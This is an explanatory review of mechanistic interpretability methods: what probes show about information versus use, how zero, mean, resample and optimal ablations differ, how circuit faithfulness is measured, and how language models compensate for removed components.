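
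A probe can establish the first condition, and its loss gives a lower bound on the amount of information. If H(Z) is the uncertainty about a property Z before seeing the activations, then the activations carry at least H(Z) minus the probe's average prediction loss. For a property with two equally common values, H(Z) is 1 bit, so if a probe's average loss is 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about the property. They may carry more, since a poor probe can miss information.

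Harding tests the other two conditions by intervening. To test for use, a researcher changes the activations so that no plausible probe can read the property as well as before, while probes for other properties give nearly the same results. The output must then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If it used information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should move both probabilities towards 50%. A switch from "is" to "was" would not count, because both verbs are singular.

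Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. A probe that outputs "verb" for this sentence would fit that explanation. To confirm the explanation, researchers would have to change the activations until probes output "noun" and check whether the model then classifies the sentence correctly.

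*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. Use is the condition that matters for deciding whether a component takes part in the ordinary computation.

### Where information and use come apart

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared what a probe can decode with what affects the output in a vision transformer that counts objects. The model keeps one vector for each image patch and an extra vector, called CLS, that gathers information from the whole image for the final answer. In the last layers, a linear probe recovered the count with more than 90% accuracy from the vectors of patches containing objects. But replacing one of these vectors with one from an image with a different count did not change the answer. This makes sense if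 the CLS vector has already gathered the information needed for the answer by then.

In the middle layers, by contrast, Huang and Chang found that probes recovered little about the count from the object patches, but replacing one patch's vector could change the answer. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a component is unused, although the replacement result depends on an intervention that mixes activity from two images.

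Recordings can sometimes show that information did not decide the answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on a language model's final layer recovered the correct answer on 73.9% of the trials that the model answered wrongly. The paper describes the information as present but not used, though it may have been used and outweighed by something else.

Models differ in how often the information that can be decoded from their activity also influences their output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that relations between a category and its parent category were often both decodable and influential in two Llama models. In Qwen3 14B, these relations were often decodable, but the directions encoding them had only a weak effect on the model's word predictions.

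In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that uses the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to decode whether a statement is true. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions wrongly, then broke its activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as many features, few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by how closely each matched the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%.

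Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features changed about 6% if they ranked high only for the probe and 1% if they were random. The gap was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the rest (12.2% against 8.5%). They also found that removing the sixteen features chosen by both their match with the probe and their recorded activity on the inputs changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the sixteen that matched the probe best. A feature can have a large weight in a probe and still contribute almost nothing if it is rarely active.

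### Neurons that respond to one class

The same question arose earlier about single neurons in image classifiers. Researchers had found many that responded mainly to one class of image, and it was natural to assume that these neurons were especially important. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this assumption with a measure of class selectivity:

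selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is a unit's mean activity on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activity on all other classes. A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Morcos and colleagues set units to zero in three networks and measured how much performance dropped. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the drop in performance was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less, mainly because of the early layers. In the third and largest network, selective units were also no more important than other units.

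Zhou and colleagues replied that overall performance is the wrong thing to measure. Removing AlexNet's bed unit lowered its overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points on one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. They confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's overall importance, but found that it predicts how much accuracy drops on the class most affected by the unit's removal. A simple classifier given a unit's selectivity for each class identified the most affected class 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess.

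The two results are compatible because they concern different behaviours. Selectivity was a useful lead in Zhou and colleagues' work, but the evidence that the units contributed came from removing them.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained networks to have less selective units. In one network, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without any loss of accuracy. This shows that a network can perform well without highly selective units, but it doesn't show that such units are unused in a network that has them.

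### Heads chosen by their attention pattern

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ran a similar test on attention heads in three language models, each of which uses about one billion parameters per token. There were four tasks:

- Indirect objects: completing sentences like the one about Mary and John.
- Greater-than: completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.
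- Successor: continuing a sequence such as the days of the week.
- Variable binding: recalling which of two people lives in which city.

For each task, Xu worked out where a head performing it should attend, and selected the five heads in each model that best fitted the pattern. The indirect-object task had two patterns, based on the Name Mover and S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 small. This gave 15 sets of five heads. Xu then replaced each head's output with its average, and did the same to five random heads from the same layers. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the result for random heads in brackets (an average of ten draws in the first four rows).

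| Attention pattern | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| S-Inhibition | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |
| Greater-than | −69 (0) | −1 (0) | −5 (0) |
| Successor | −38 (−21.0) | −81 (−57.5) | −2 (−21.3) |
| Variable binding | +37 (−7.6) | −27 (+6.0) | −9 (about −6) |

In six of the 15 sets, removing the selected heads lowered accuracy by at least five points, and by at least three times as much as removing random heads did. In four sets, accuracy fell by less than twice as much as with random heads. It changed by two points or less in three sets and rose in the other two. Accuracy does not reflect every effect, however. In two of the three sets where it barely changed, the model's logit difference shrank considerably (from 3.95 to 0.95 in one case).

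Xu also removed the variable-binding heads one at a time. Of these 15 heads, three helped the model reach the right answer, six hindered it and six made little difference. All five of Pythia's selected heads hindered it, and removing them together raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. These heads were still part of the ordinary computation, since they helped produce the model's wrong answers, but nobody could have told from their attention patterns that they reduced accuracy.

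Four of Pythia's five heads attended mainly to the first token of the text, as many heads do regardless of what the text is about. When Xu excluded such heads and selected five others, removing those five lowered accuracy by 16 points. But the same filter failed in OLMo, where all five of the original heads attended mainly to the first token, including the three that supported the right answer. Removing their replacements changed accuracy by less than one point.

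There are two reasons to treat these counts with caution. First, removing Pythia's name-mover heads alone raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing the S-Inhibition heads alone lowered it by 33, but removing both groups lowered it by 53. A head that seems irrelevant by itself may therefore matter in combination with others. Second, Xu reports that GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in only 57% of the sentences, while Wang and colleagues measured 99.3% on very similar sentences. Xu does not explain the discrepancy, which may come from different prompts or a different set-up. Even so, heads with the expected pattern differed so much in their effects that the pattern alone is not enough to establish a head's role.

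### Silent and active components

Researchers need the natural distribution for the matching condition. To establish it, they have to record which values occur together, as well as the values each component takes. In the network where A₁ and A₂ both equal x, each component takes the values 2, 3 and 4, but A₁ = 2 never occurs with A₂ = 4.

Recordings can also show that a component is inactive. If a neuron's output is already zero on some input, setting it to zero changes nothing, so researchers don't need to run that test. For a language model, they rely on a sample of inputs. If a neuron outputs zero on 10,000 randomly chosen ordinary inputs, they can be 95% confident that it is active on fewer than about 0.03% of such inputs. This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of input, on which units like those that Liu and Chen planted could become active.

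Attention heads are harder to classify as inactive because a head's attention weights always add up to one, so it nearly always adds something to the residual stream. The three OLMo heads that supported variable binding attended mainly to the first token, so this pattern doesn't necessarily mean a head is inactive.

Recording an active component's values cannot show whether it contributes to the output. Suppose the toy network had another component, C = x, with no connection to the output. C would equal A on every input, and a probe could decode x perfectly from either one, although only A contributes to y.

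## Removing a component: four kinds of ablation

Overwriting a component shows whether the output depends on it. In the toy network, overwriting the unconnected component C never changes y, but overwriting A can. How much y changes depends on the new value. Ablation only requires a value that carries no information about the current input, and many values meet this requirement.

Researchers have four main options. Write M(x) for the network's output on input x, A(x) for the component's ordinary value, and M_A(x, a) for the output when someone sets the component to a and lets everything after it respond. The ablated network then computes one of the following:

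- Zero ablation: M_A(x, 0)
- Mean ablation: M_A(x, μ), where μ is the average of A over a set of reference inputs
- Resample ablation: M_A(x, A(x′)), where x′ is a reference input drawn at random, independently of x
- Optimal ablation: M_A(x, a\*), where a\* is the constant a that minimises the average loss between M_A(x, a) and M(x)

### What each kind removes

Zero ablation shows how the network performs without the component. In a transformer, it is equivalent to deleting the component, because components only add their outputs to the residual stream (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*). Mean ablation in effect replaces the component with a fixed vector, which removes whatever varies across the reference inputs and keeps whatever is constant.

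The choice of ablation matters for components whose output never changes, such as a neuron that always outputs 5. Mean and resample ablation both replace its output with 5, so they change nothing, and optimal ablation can also use 5. Only zero ablation shows that a later neuron depends on it. This is a reason to use zero ablation when listing every part of the ordinary computation, including the parts that do the same thing every time. The other three are better suited to explaining why different inputs get different answers.

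Zero has no special meaning in most networks, however. Wang and colleagues call it arbitrary because later components may rely on the average activation, and they found that using it gave noisy results. Networks trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen components to zero during training, are an exception. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that such a network learns to treat zero as a sign that the component is providing no information. They add that dropout encourages redundancy, which makes it harder to assign a behaviour to particular components.

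Resample ablation replaces a component's value with one that the component really takes, usually on a different input. It measures how much the output depends on the component having the right value for the current input rather than a plausible wrong one. Optimal ablation measures how well the network could perform if the component carried no information and the replacement did as little harm as possible.

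### The four ablations in the toy network

In the toy network, A = x, B = ReLU(2 − A), D = ReLU(A − 5) and y = A + B + 10D, and the ordinary inputs are 2, 3 and 4. Replacing A in each of the four ways gives these errors:

| Ablation | Value imposed on A | Resulting y | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Resample | 2, 3 or 4 at random | same as A | 1.33 |
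| Optimal | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |

Under zero ablation, y should be 2, 3 and 4 but is always 2, so the squared errors are 0, 1 and 4, with a mean of 5/3. (If B did not respond, y would be 0 and the mean squared error would be 29/3.) Under mean ablation, the squared errors are 1, 0 and 1, with a mean of 2/3. Resampling gives nine equally likely pairs of an input and an imposed value. The squared error is 0 for three pairs, 1 for four and 4 for two, with a mean of 4/3.

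The same component in the same network is therefore 2.5 times as important by one method as by another. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant if the loss is squared error and the output depends linearly on the component. The toy network meets both conditions for values of A between 2 and 5, so mean and optimal ablation tie. They need not tie in language models, which are generally highly nonlinear.

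### Lost information and misleading values

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the input. All four kinds above are total, but adding random noise to a component's ordinary value is not, because the noisy value still depends on the original. Li and Janson prove that no total ablation has a lower average loss than replacing the component's value with the optimal constant.

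Let g(a) be the average loss over ordinary inputs when the component is fixed at a, and let a\* be the constant that minimizes g. A total ablation draws the component's value independently of the input, so its average loss is an average of g(a) over the values it draws. That average cannot be lower than g(a\*), the loss under optimal ablation. In the toy network, g(2) = 5/3, g(3) = 2/3 and g(4) = 5/3. Resampling draws each value a third of the time, so its average loss is 4/3, while optimal ablation always uses 3 and has an average loss of 2/3.

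Li and Janson use this result to separate two kinds of damage. An ablation deletes the information that the component carried about the input. It may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The network then processes the input as if it were a different one, or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information were missing, a sensible output would be 50% for each label. If the researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier assigns probability 1 to the wrong label, and the loss in their example is infinite, compared with log 2 for the even split.

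Every total ablation deletes all of the component's information, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above that of optimal ablation to spoofing. By their method, deleting A's information raises the toy network's loss by 0.67, and spoofing adds a further 1.00 under zero ablation or 0.67 under resampling.

They measured the same thing for all 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. Their loss was the KL divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's probabilities are from the intact model's. They also compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which replaces the component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names. They consider this the best of the earlier methods when researchers can construct suitable pairs of sentences, because it changes so little else, although it is not a total ablation.

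| Ablation | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

If Li and Janson are right about spoofing, inserting the zero itself causes almost nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation for a typical component. Zero ablation also ranks the components' importance noticeably differently, and rescaling the losses could not correct this.

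### Whether the best constant is a typical one

The ablation with the lowest loss may not be the one that disturbs the network least. Consider another small network, with A = x, a second component R = ReLU(x − 10A), and output y = A + R. On the inputs 2, 3 and 4, R is always zero and y equals A. Mean ablation sets A to 3 and has an error of 0.67. Setting A to 0, a value it never takes on these inputs, makes R equal to x, so the output is always right. The optimal constant is therefore 0, with no loss, and A would count as dispensable under optimal ablation. But the output is right only because the ablation activates R, which is zero on every ordinary input.

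Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms that the model did not previously use for a task. They doubt that a model would have many of these for a complex task, because such redundancy would waste capacity, but GPT-2 small has at least some, such as its Backup Name Mover Heads. Their procedure may provide some protection against this in practice, because it starts from the mean and adjusts the constant in small steps that reduce the loss. In the example above, the search would stay at 3 and never reach 0, because the loss rises on both sides of 3. The result then depends on where the search started as well as on the definition of optimal ablation.

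Setting a component to a typical value can still put the network in an atypical state. Li and Janson observe that a neuron's value can usually be worked out almost exactly from the others in its layer, so nearly any change to one component creates a combination that would not occur naturally. They consider this objection too broad to be useful, since what matters is how later components respond. This fits the idea of a range of invariance, but researchers can't tell from the loss alone whether the network has stayed inside that range, so they still have to apply the matching condition to a\*.

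### Ablating a component and ablating everything else

So far the question has been whether a network needs one component. Researchers can also ablate everything except a proposed circuit, to test whether the circuit is enough. The first experiment tests necessity and the second sufficiency. The faithfulness scores in earlier sections all measure sufficiency. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) pairs faithfulness with a measure of necessity called completeness, which compares the network without the circuit to the network with everything ablated. In the notation of Rai and colleagues' faithfulness score, this is

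(m(network without circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

A perfect circuit has a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can do the task.

The two tests give different results in the network where A₁ and A₂ both equal x, and y is the larger of A₁ and A₂. Either component is sufficient by itself, so neither is necessary, as with a person's two kidneys.

A component can also pass the test of sufficiency without playing a part in the network's ordinary computation. In the network with A and R, if a researcher proposes R as the whole circuit and sets A to zero, R will reproduce the output perfectly, even though it contributes nothing in any ordinary run. Mean ablation would expose the mistake, because with A held at its mean of 3, R stays inactive and the output no longer changes with the input.

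Trained language models also have circuits that are sufficient but not necessary. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits for 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories. With 20 neurons each, 14 of the circuits retained at least 95% of the probability that the model gave to the expected word. Removing the circuit reduced that probability to a fifth or less for 11 prompts. For some prompts, a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but much of the probability remained when the circuit was removed. The paper attributes this to redundant pathways.

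### The circuit for indirect objects

In 2022, Wang and colleagues published the circuit that later researchers have tested most. They found it by starting at the output of GPT-2 small and working backwards. They first looked for the heads that directly affected the choice between "Mary" and "John", then for the heads that influenced those, and so on. The circuit's 26 heads fall into seven classes. One class, the Negative Name Mover Heads, lowers the score of the right name. Wang and colleagues speculate that this helps the model hedge, because training heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

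Their faithfulness figure of 87% comes from mean ablation, with an unusual choice of reference inputs. They averaged over sentences with three different names, such as one in which a third person gives away the drink. In sentences like the one about Mary and John, a name always occurs twice, and averaging over them would preserve that fact, which is part of what the circuit has to work out. They also averaged separately for each sentence template, so a head's mean still contains information about the sentence's grammar. The circuit therefore only had to work out which name should come next, because the template already determined that a name should.

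Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running normally. In a preliminary test, ablating all the MLPs after the first layer made the model unable to do the task. The 87% figure therefore measures how well the 26 heads do without the other 118 in an otherwise intact model.

Wang and colleagues did not consider faithfulness sufficient. For comparison, they built a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads, and it was more faithful than the published circuit. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's 3.56, while the published circuit's fell short by 0.46.

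They therefore added a stricter form of completeness. Take any set K of heads in the circuit, remove it from both the circuit and the whole model, and compare the logit differences:

incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

If the circuit includes everything that matters, the two should stay close for every K. They did when K was a random set or one of the seven classes, but the simpler circuit failed this test. When Wang and colleagues searched for the worst case by adding heads to K one at a time, however, they found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The simpler circuit did about as badly on this search. Components outside the 26 heads can evidently perform much of the task once certain heads are missing, though they may contribute only then.

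### How the score changes with the ablation

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in the same model in a different way. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular token positions, but had tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating a connection instead sends the replacement value to only one later component, while the others receive the ordinary value.

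Ablating connections gave much higher scores. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Ablating at every token position, rather than only at those the circuit specifies, also lowered the scores. Computing the mean over a larger set of reference sentences raised them.

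The results also depended on the order of averaging. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences and then calculated the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each sentence and then averaged those, which gave substantially higher figures. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The first method gives 2/2.05, or 98%. The second averages 75% and 1,000%, which gives 538%. In the real data, a few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

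Those outliers come from dividing by small numbers, but the scores also varied widely among less extreme sentences. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. This is a more serious problem than the choice of formula for a claim about how the model computes its answer, because a circuit that is too strong on some sentences and too weak on others can have a good average without being the mechanism in either case.

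Some of the disagreement between ablation methods is legitimate, because each method defines a different task for the circuit. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that determines whether the model outputs a name at all, and mean ablation to those who take for granted that it will. They found the same ambiguity in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One connection in it carried only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resample ablation, which preserves it.

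Li and Janson's results add to the dispute over the GPT-2 circuit. They searched by computer for the circuits with the lowest loss under each kind of ablation. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit as large as the hand-made one had a loss only 29% lower. Under the other methods they tested, circuits with fewer connections had losses 84% to 85% lower. They take this as a sign that spoofing had made the hand-made circuit look worse than it was. That is plausible, but the results could also mean that optimal ablation makes the hand-made circuit look better than it is, because it fits the constants to each circuit under test.

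### Weight-sparse transformers

Ablating a whole attention head can be fat-handed, because the head's output may also carry information that the hypothesis isn't about. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI addressed this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

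They then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they trained a mask that switched individual neurons and channels on or off, to find the smallest set that kept the loss on the task at a target level. They held everything outside the set at its mean over the training data. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models with the same loss on the training data.

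One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and channels) and 9 connections. An early MLP computes two signals at the opening mark. The first is positive for any quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the answer.

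To test sufficiency, Gao and colleagues set everything outside each circuit to its mean, and the circuit still did its task. To test necessity, they ablated only the circuit, and the model did much worse. They took the means over all kinds of Python code, which makes the sufficiency test more demanding than using means over similar sentences. The means keep little task-specific information, so the circuit has to supply more of it. In one task, the model has to recall whether a variable is a set or a string. Copying values between paired prompts with the same variable name missed the part of the circuit that carries the name, but mean ablation found it.

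They concede that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activity with values from other inputs. Early in the project, they found it much harder to get a circuit to work when the excluded nodes took random values from the training data instead of their means. They defend mean ablation by arguing that an unnatural state should harm performance far more often than help it, so the method is unlikely to overstate how well a circuit performs. This argument is good for a circuit proposed in advance, but weaker for a search that adjusts a mask to reduce the loss, because such a search favours the rare cases where the unnatural state helps. A replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not match the model's "true computations".

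The best support for one of the circuits comes from predictions about the intact model, so it doesn't depend on the choice of ablation. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold to determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two. If the model works this way, a long list should dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list as if it were flat. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model did make this mistake on long lists, and that the mistakes varied with the strength of the averaged signal. They could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Ordinary models of similar ability failed on long lists too, so the errors alone would be weak evidence for this mechanism, but their match with the internal signal makes the evidence stronger.

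### A model of fly vision

Most of these studies compare ablations on a few circuits. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, intervened on every connection of a network in turn. The network is a model of the fruit fly's visual system, with wiring based on the anatomy of real flies and 734 adjustable numbers trained to estimate motion in films. It has 604 connections, each of which stands for all the contacts between one type of cell and another. Dhawan measured the effect of each connection on two behaviours, in ten trained copies of the network, under several kinds of replacement:

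- Zero: the connection transmits nothing.
- Held-out mean: it transmits its average current from films of motion in other directions.
- Counterfactual: it transmits, frame by frame, its current from the film used for the other behaviour.

For each copy and behaviour, Dhawan listed the 20 most influential connections under each replacement. On average, only 6.6 connections appeared on all three lists for one behaviour and 5.3 for the other. If a researcher had used only one replacement, about two thirds of their top 20 would have depended on which one they chose.

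Intervening on every connection is too slow in large models, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. Dhawan compared such estimates with the measured effects of replacing connections with their held-out means. Estimates designed for that replacement had a rank correlation of 0.872 with the measured effects, while estimates designed for zero ablation had a correlation of 0.126. In every comparison, however, both kinds of estimate ranked a connection from the true top 20 above one from outside it more than 91% of the time. An estimate designed for one kind of ablation can therefore help identify candidates for the most influential connections under another, but its effect sizes do not apply there.

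Dhawan also tried a form of mean ablation that breaks Li and Janson's rule of independence, replacing each current with its average over the same film the network was watching. This removes changes over time, but the average still contains information about the film, such as the direction of motion. In 16 of 20 cases, a search found a set of connections that reproduced the network's responses to at least six of eight films with everything else ablated this way. These sets had a median of 4.5 connections. Only 3 of the 16 contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the part of the network that reads out the motion. The other 13 could not have carried the signal from input to output, so the information must have come from the averages. Under zero ablation, the same kind of search found no adequate set of up to 60 connections in any of the ten copies of the network. Adding connections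 in order of their measured individual effects took a median of 320 of the 604 connections to reach an adequate set.

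## How removal misleads: compensation and side effects

Whatever value a researcher puts in a component's place, an ablation measures both what the component was doing and how the rest of the network responds to its loss. It can therefore make a working component look unused if later components compensate for the loss, or make a component that contributes nothing look essential if the loss disrupts them.

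### Working parts that look idle

In the toy network, B's response to zero ablation of A reduces the mean squared error from 9.67 to 1.67, which hides about 83% of the damage. At x = 2, B's response hides all of the damage, so someone who tested only that input would conclude that A does nothing.

Wang and colleagues encountered compensation in GPT-2 small while checking whether they had missed any Name Mover Heads. They disabled the three they had already found all at once, and to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then searched again for heads that directly affected the output, and named the eight strongest the Backup Name Mover Heads. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal and measured a drop in logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage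 as the sum of their individual effects.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured two effects for each layer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer, and the total effect also includes the response of later layers when the layer is ablated. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation also deprives later layers of information. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more. Such responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the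 lost score.

Wang and colleagues had guessed that GPT-2 learned to compensate because of dropout. But Google DeepMind trained Chinchilla 7B without dropout, so a model can acquire self-repair without it. (Dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2.)

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text from the models' training data, and defined

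self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head's direct effect on a logit is 0.5 and ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed some self-repair. It was incomplete on average, and even for a single head it varied widely between tokens, from close to zero to more than the head's whole direct effect.

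Rushing and Nanda find it somewhat reassuring that compensation is incomplete. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so even a large proportional underestimate will rarely change which heads stand out. Removal is less reliable for borderline heads and for narrow tasks like the one about Mary and John, where compensation can be almost complete.

### Where the compensation comes from

Some of it is arithmetic. Before a transformer turns the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a scale factor proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, and dividing by a smaller factor amplifies whatever is left. For a head in the last layer of a model with nothing after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

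change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

where S and S′ are the scale factors before and after the ablation. Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. A 2% change in scale has hidden 0.19 of the 0.5, though no component has taken over the head's work. Across many layers, this normalisation offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure that Rushing and Nanda treat as rough. It also depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the scale factor shrank 91% of the time under resample ablation and every time under zero ablation.

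Another source of compensation is erasure, in which a later component partly cancels what an earlier one writes. Suppose P adds 4 to a logit, and N takes P's output as input and adds −0.7 times as much, or −2.8. Removing P also reduces N's contribution to zero, so the logit falls by 1.2, not 4. McGrath and colleagues found MLP layers that behave like N. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this to small sets of neurons, which differ from prompt to prompt. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron could make up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined.

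Erasure and reserves both shrink the effect of an ablation, but the small effect should be interpreted differently in each case. With P and N, it is accurate even for ordinary changes, because raising P by 1 raises the output by only 0.3. In the toy network, it is an artefact, because the ablation moves A outside the range in which y follows it one for one.

Which of the two is more common in language models? Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair is the release of a relationship that already exists in the intact model. They had four models judge statements as true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They then moved those neurons in steps from their ordinary value (λ = 1)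 through the midpoint (λ = 0) to their value on the partner statement (λ = −1), and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the right verdict. Their model of the response is a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

If a component switched on only after a loss, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they contributed more as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two values in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

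This is good evidence that a lot of compensation is in place before ablation. It does not show that reserves like B are absent, because Ahmad and colleagues established the law only for values of λ between −1 and 1. B would have a slope of zero in that range, since moving A between 2 and 4 never activates it. They show that zero ablation can push a neuron well outside the range, where a reserve might switch on. They also chose the 81 directions for their connection to words about truth and falsity, and studied only this task in the four larger models. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's work, perhaps because swapping the value of one neuron doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream.

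Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the compensation into its sources exactly:

harm = deficit − release − backup − normalisation

The deficit is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lose, and the harm is how much the logit difference falls. Compensation is the deficit minus the harm. Release is the change in copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a name the model already predicts, and lower it less when earlier heads support that name less. Backup is the net change in all other heads and MLPs. In GPT-2 XL, on sentences like the one about Mary and John, zeroing the ten heads that most directly supported the right name produced 0.97 logits of compensation. Backup accounted for 0.51, release for 0.32 and normalisation for 0.14.

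They also compared six Pythia models, removing enough heads from each to cause a deficit of 0.5. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, compensated by about 0.55 and so did slightly better without the heads. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the deficit remained. Much of the difference arose because the large model had less suppression to release. Before any damage, its suppression heads subtracted only 0.2 logits, compared with about 1.1 in the small model. Its other heads also compensated less. The OPT family of models showed the same trend. If the trend extends to other tasks and to much larger models, single ablations will understate a component's role less in those cases than they do in GPT-2 small, where researchers have studied the problem most.

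### Whether a backup belongs to the ordinary computation

By the definition used so far, B is not part of the ordinary computation on the inputs 2, 3 and 4. B can replace A after the network is damaged, but that ability cannot explain any answer the intact network gave.

The case for including backups is that an account of the intact network alone can't predict what happens when a part fails. This is why a circuit without the backups fails Wang and colleagues' completeness test. Gong and colleagues argue that explaining a self-repairing model means describing how causal responsibility shifts when the model is disrupted. Anyone who wants to suppress a behaviour by disabling components needs this information, because a backup could restore it.

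Whether to include backup components depends on the purpose. An explanation of why a model did something should leave them out unless they were contributing at the time, but a plan to control what the model will do after an intervention must include them.

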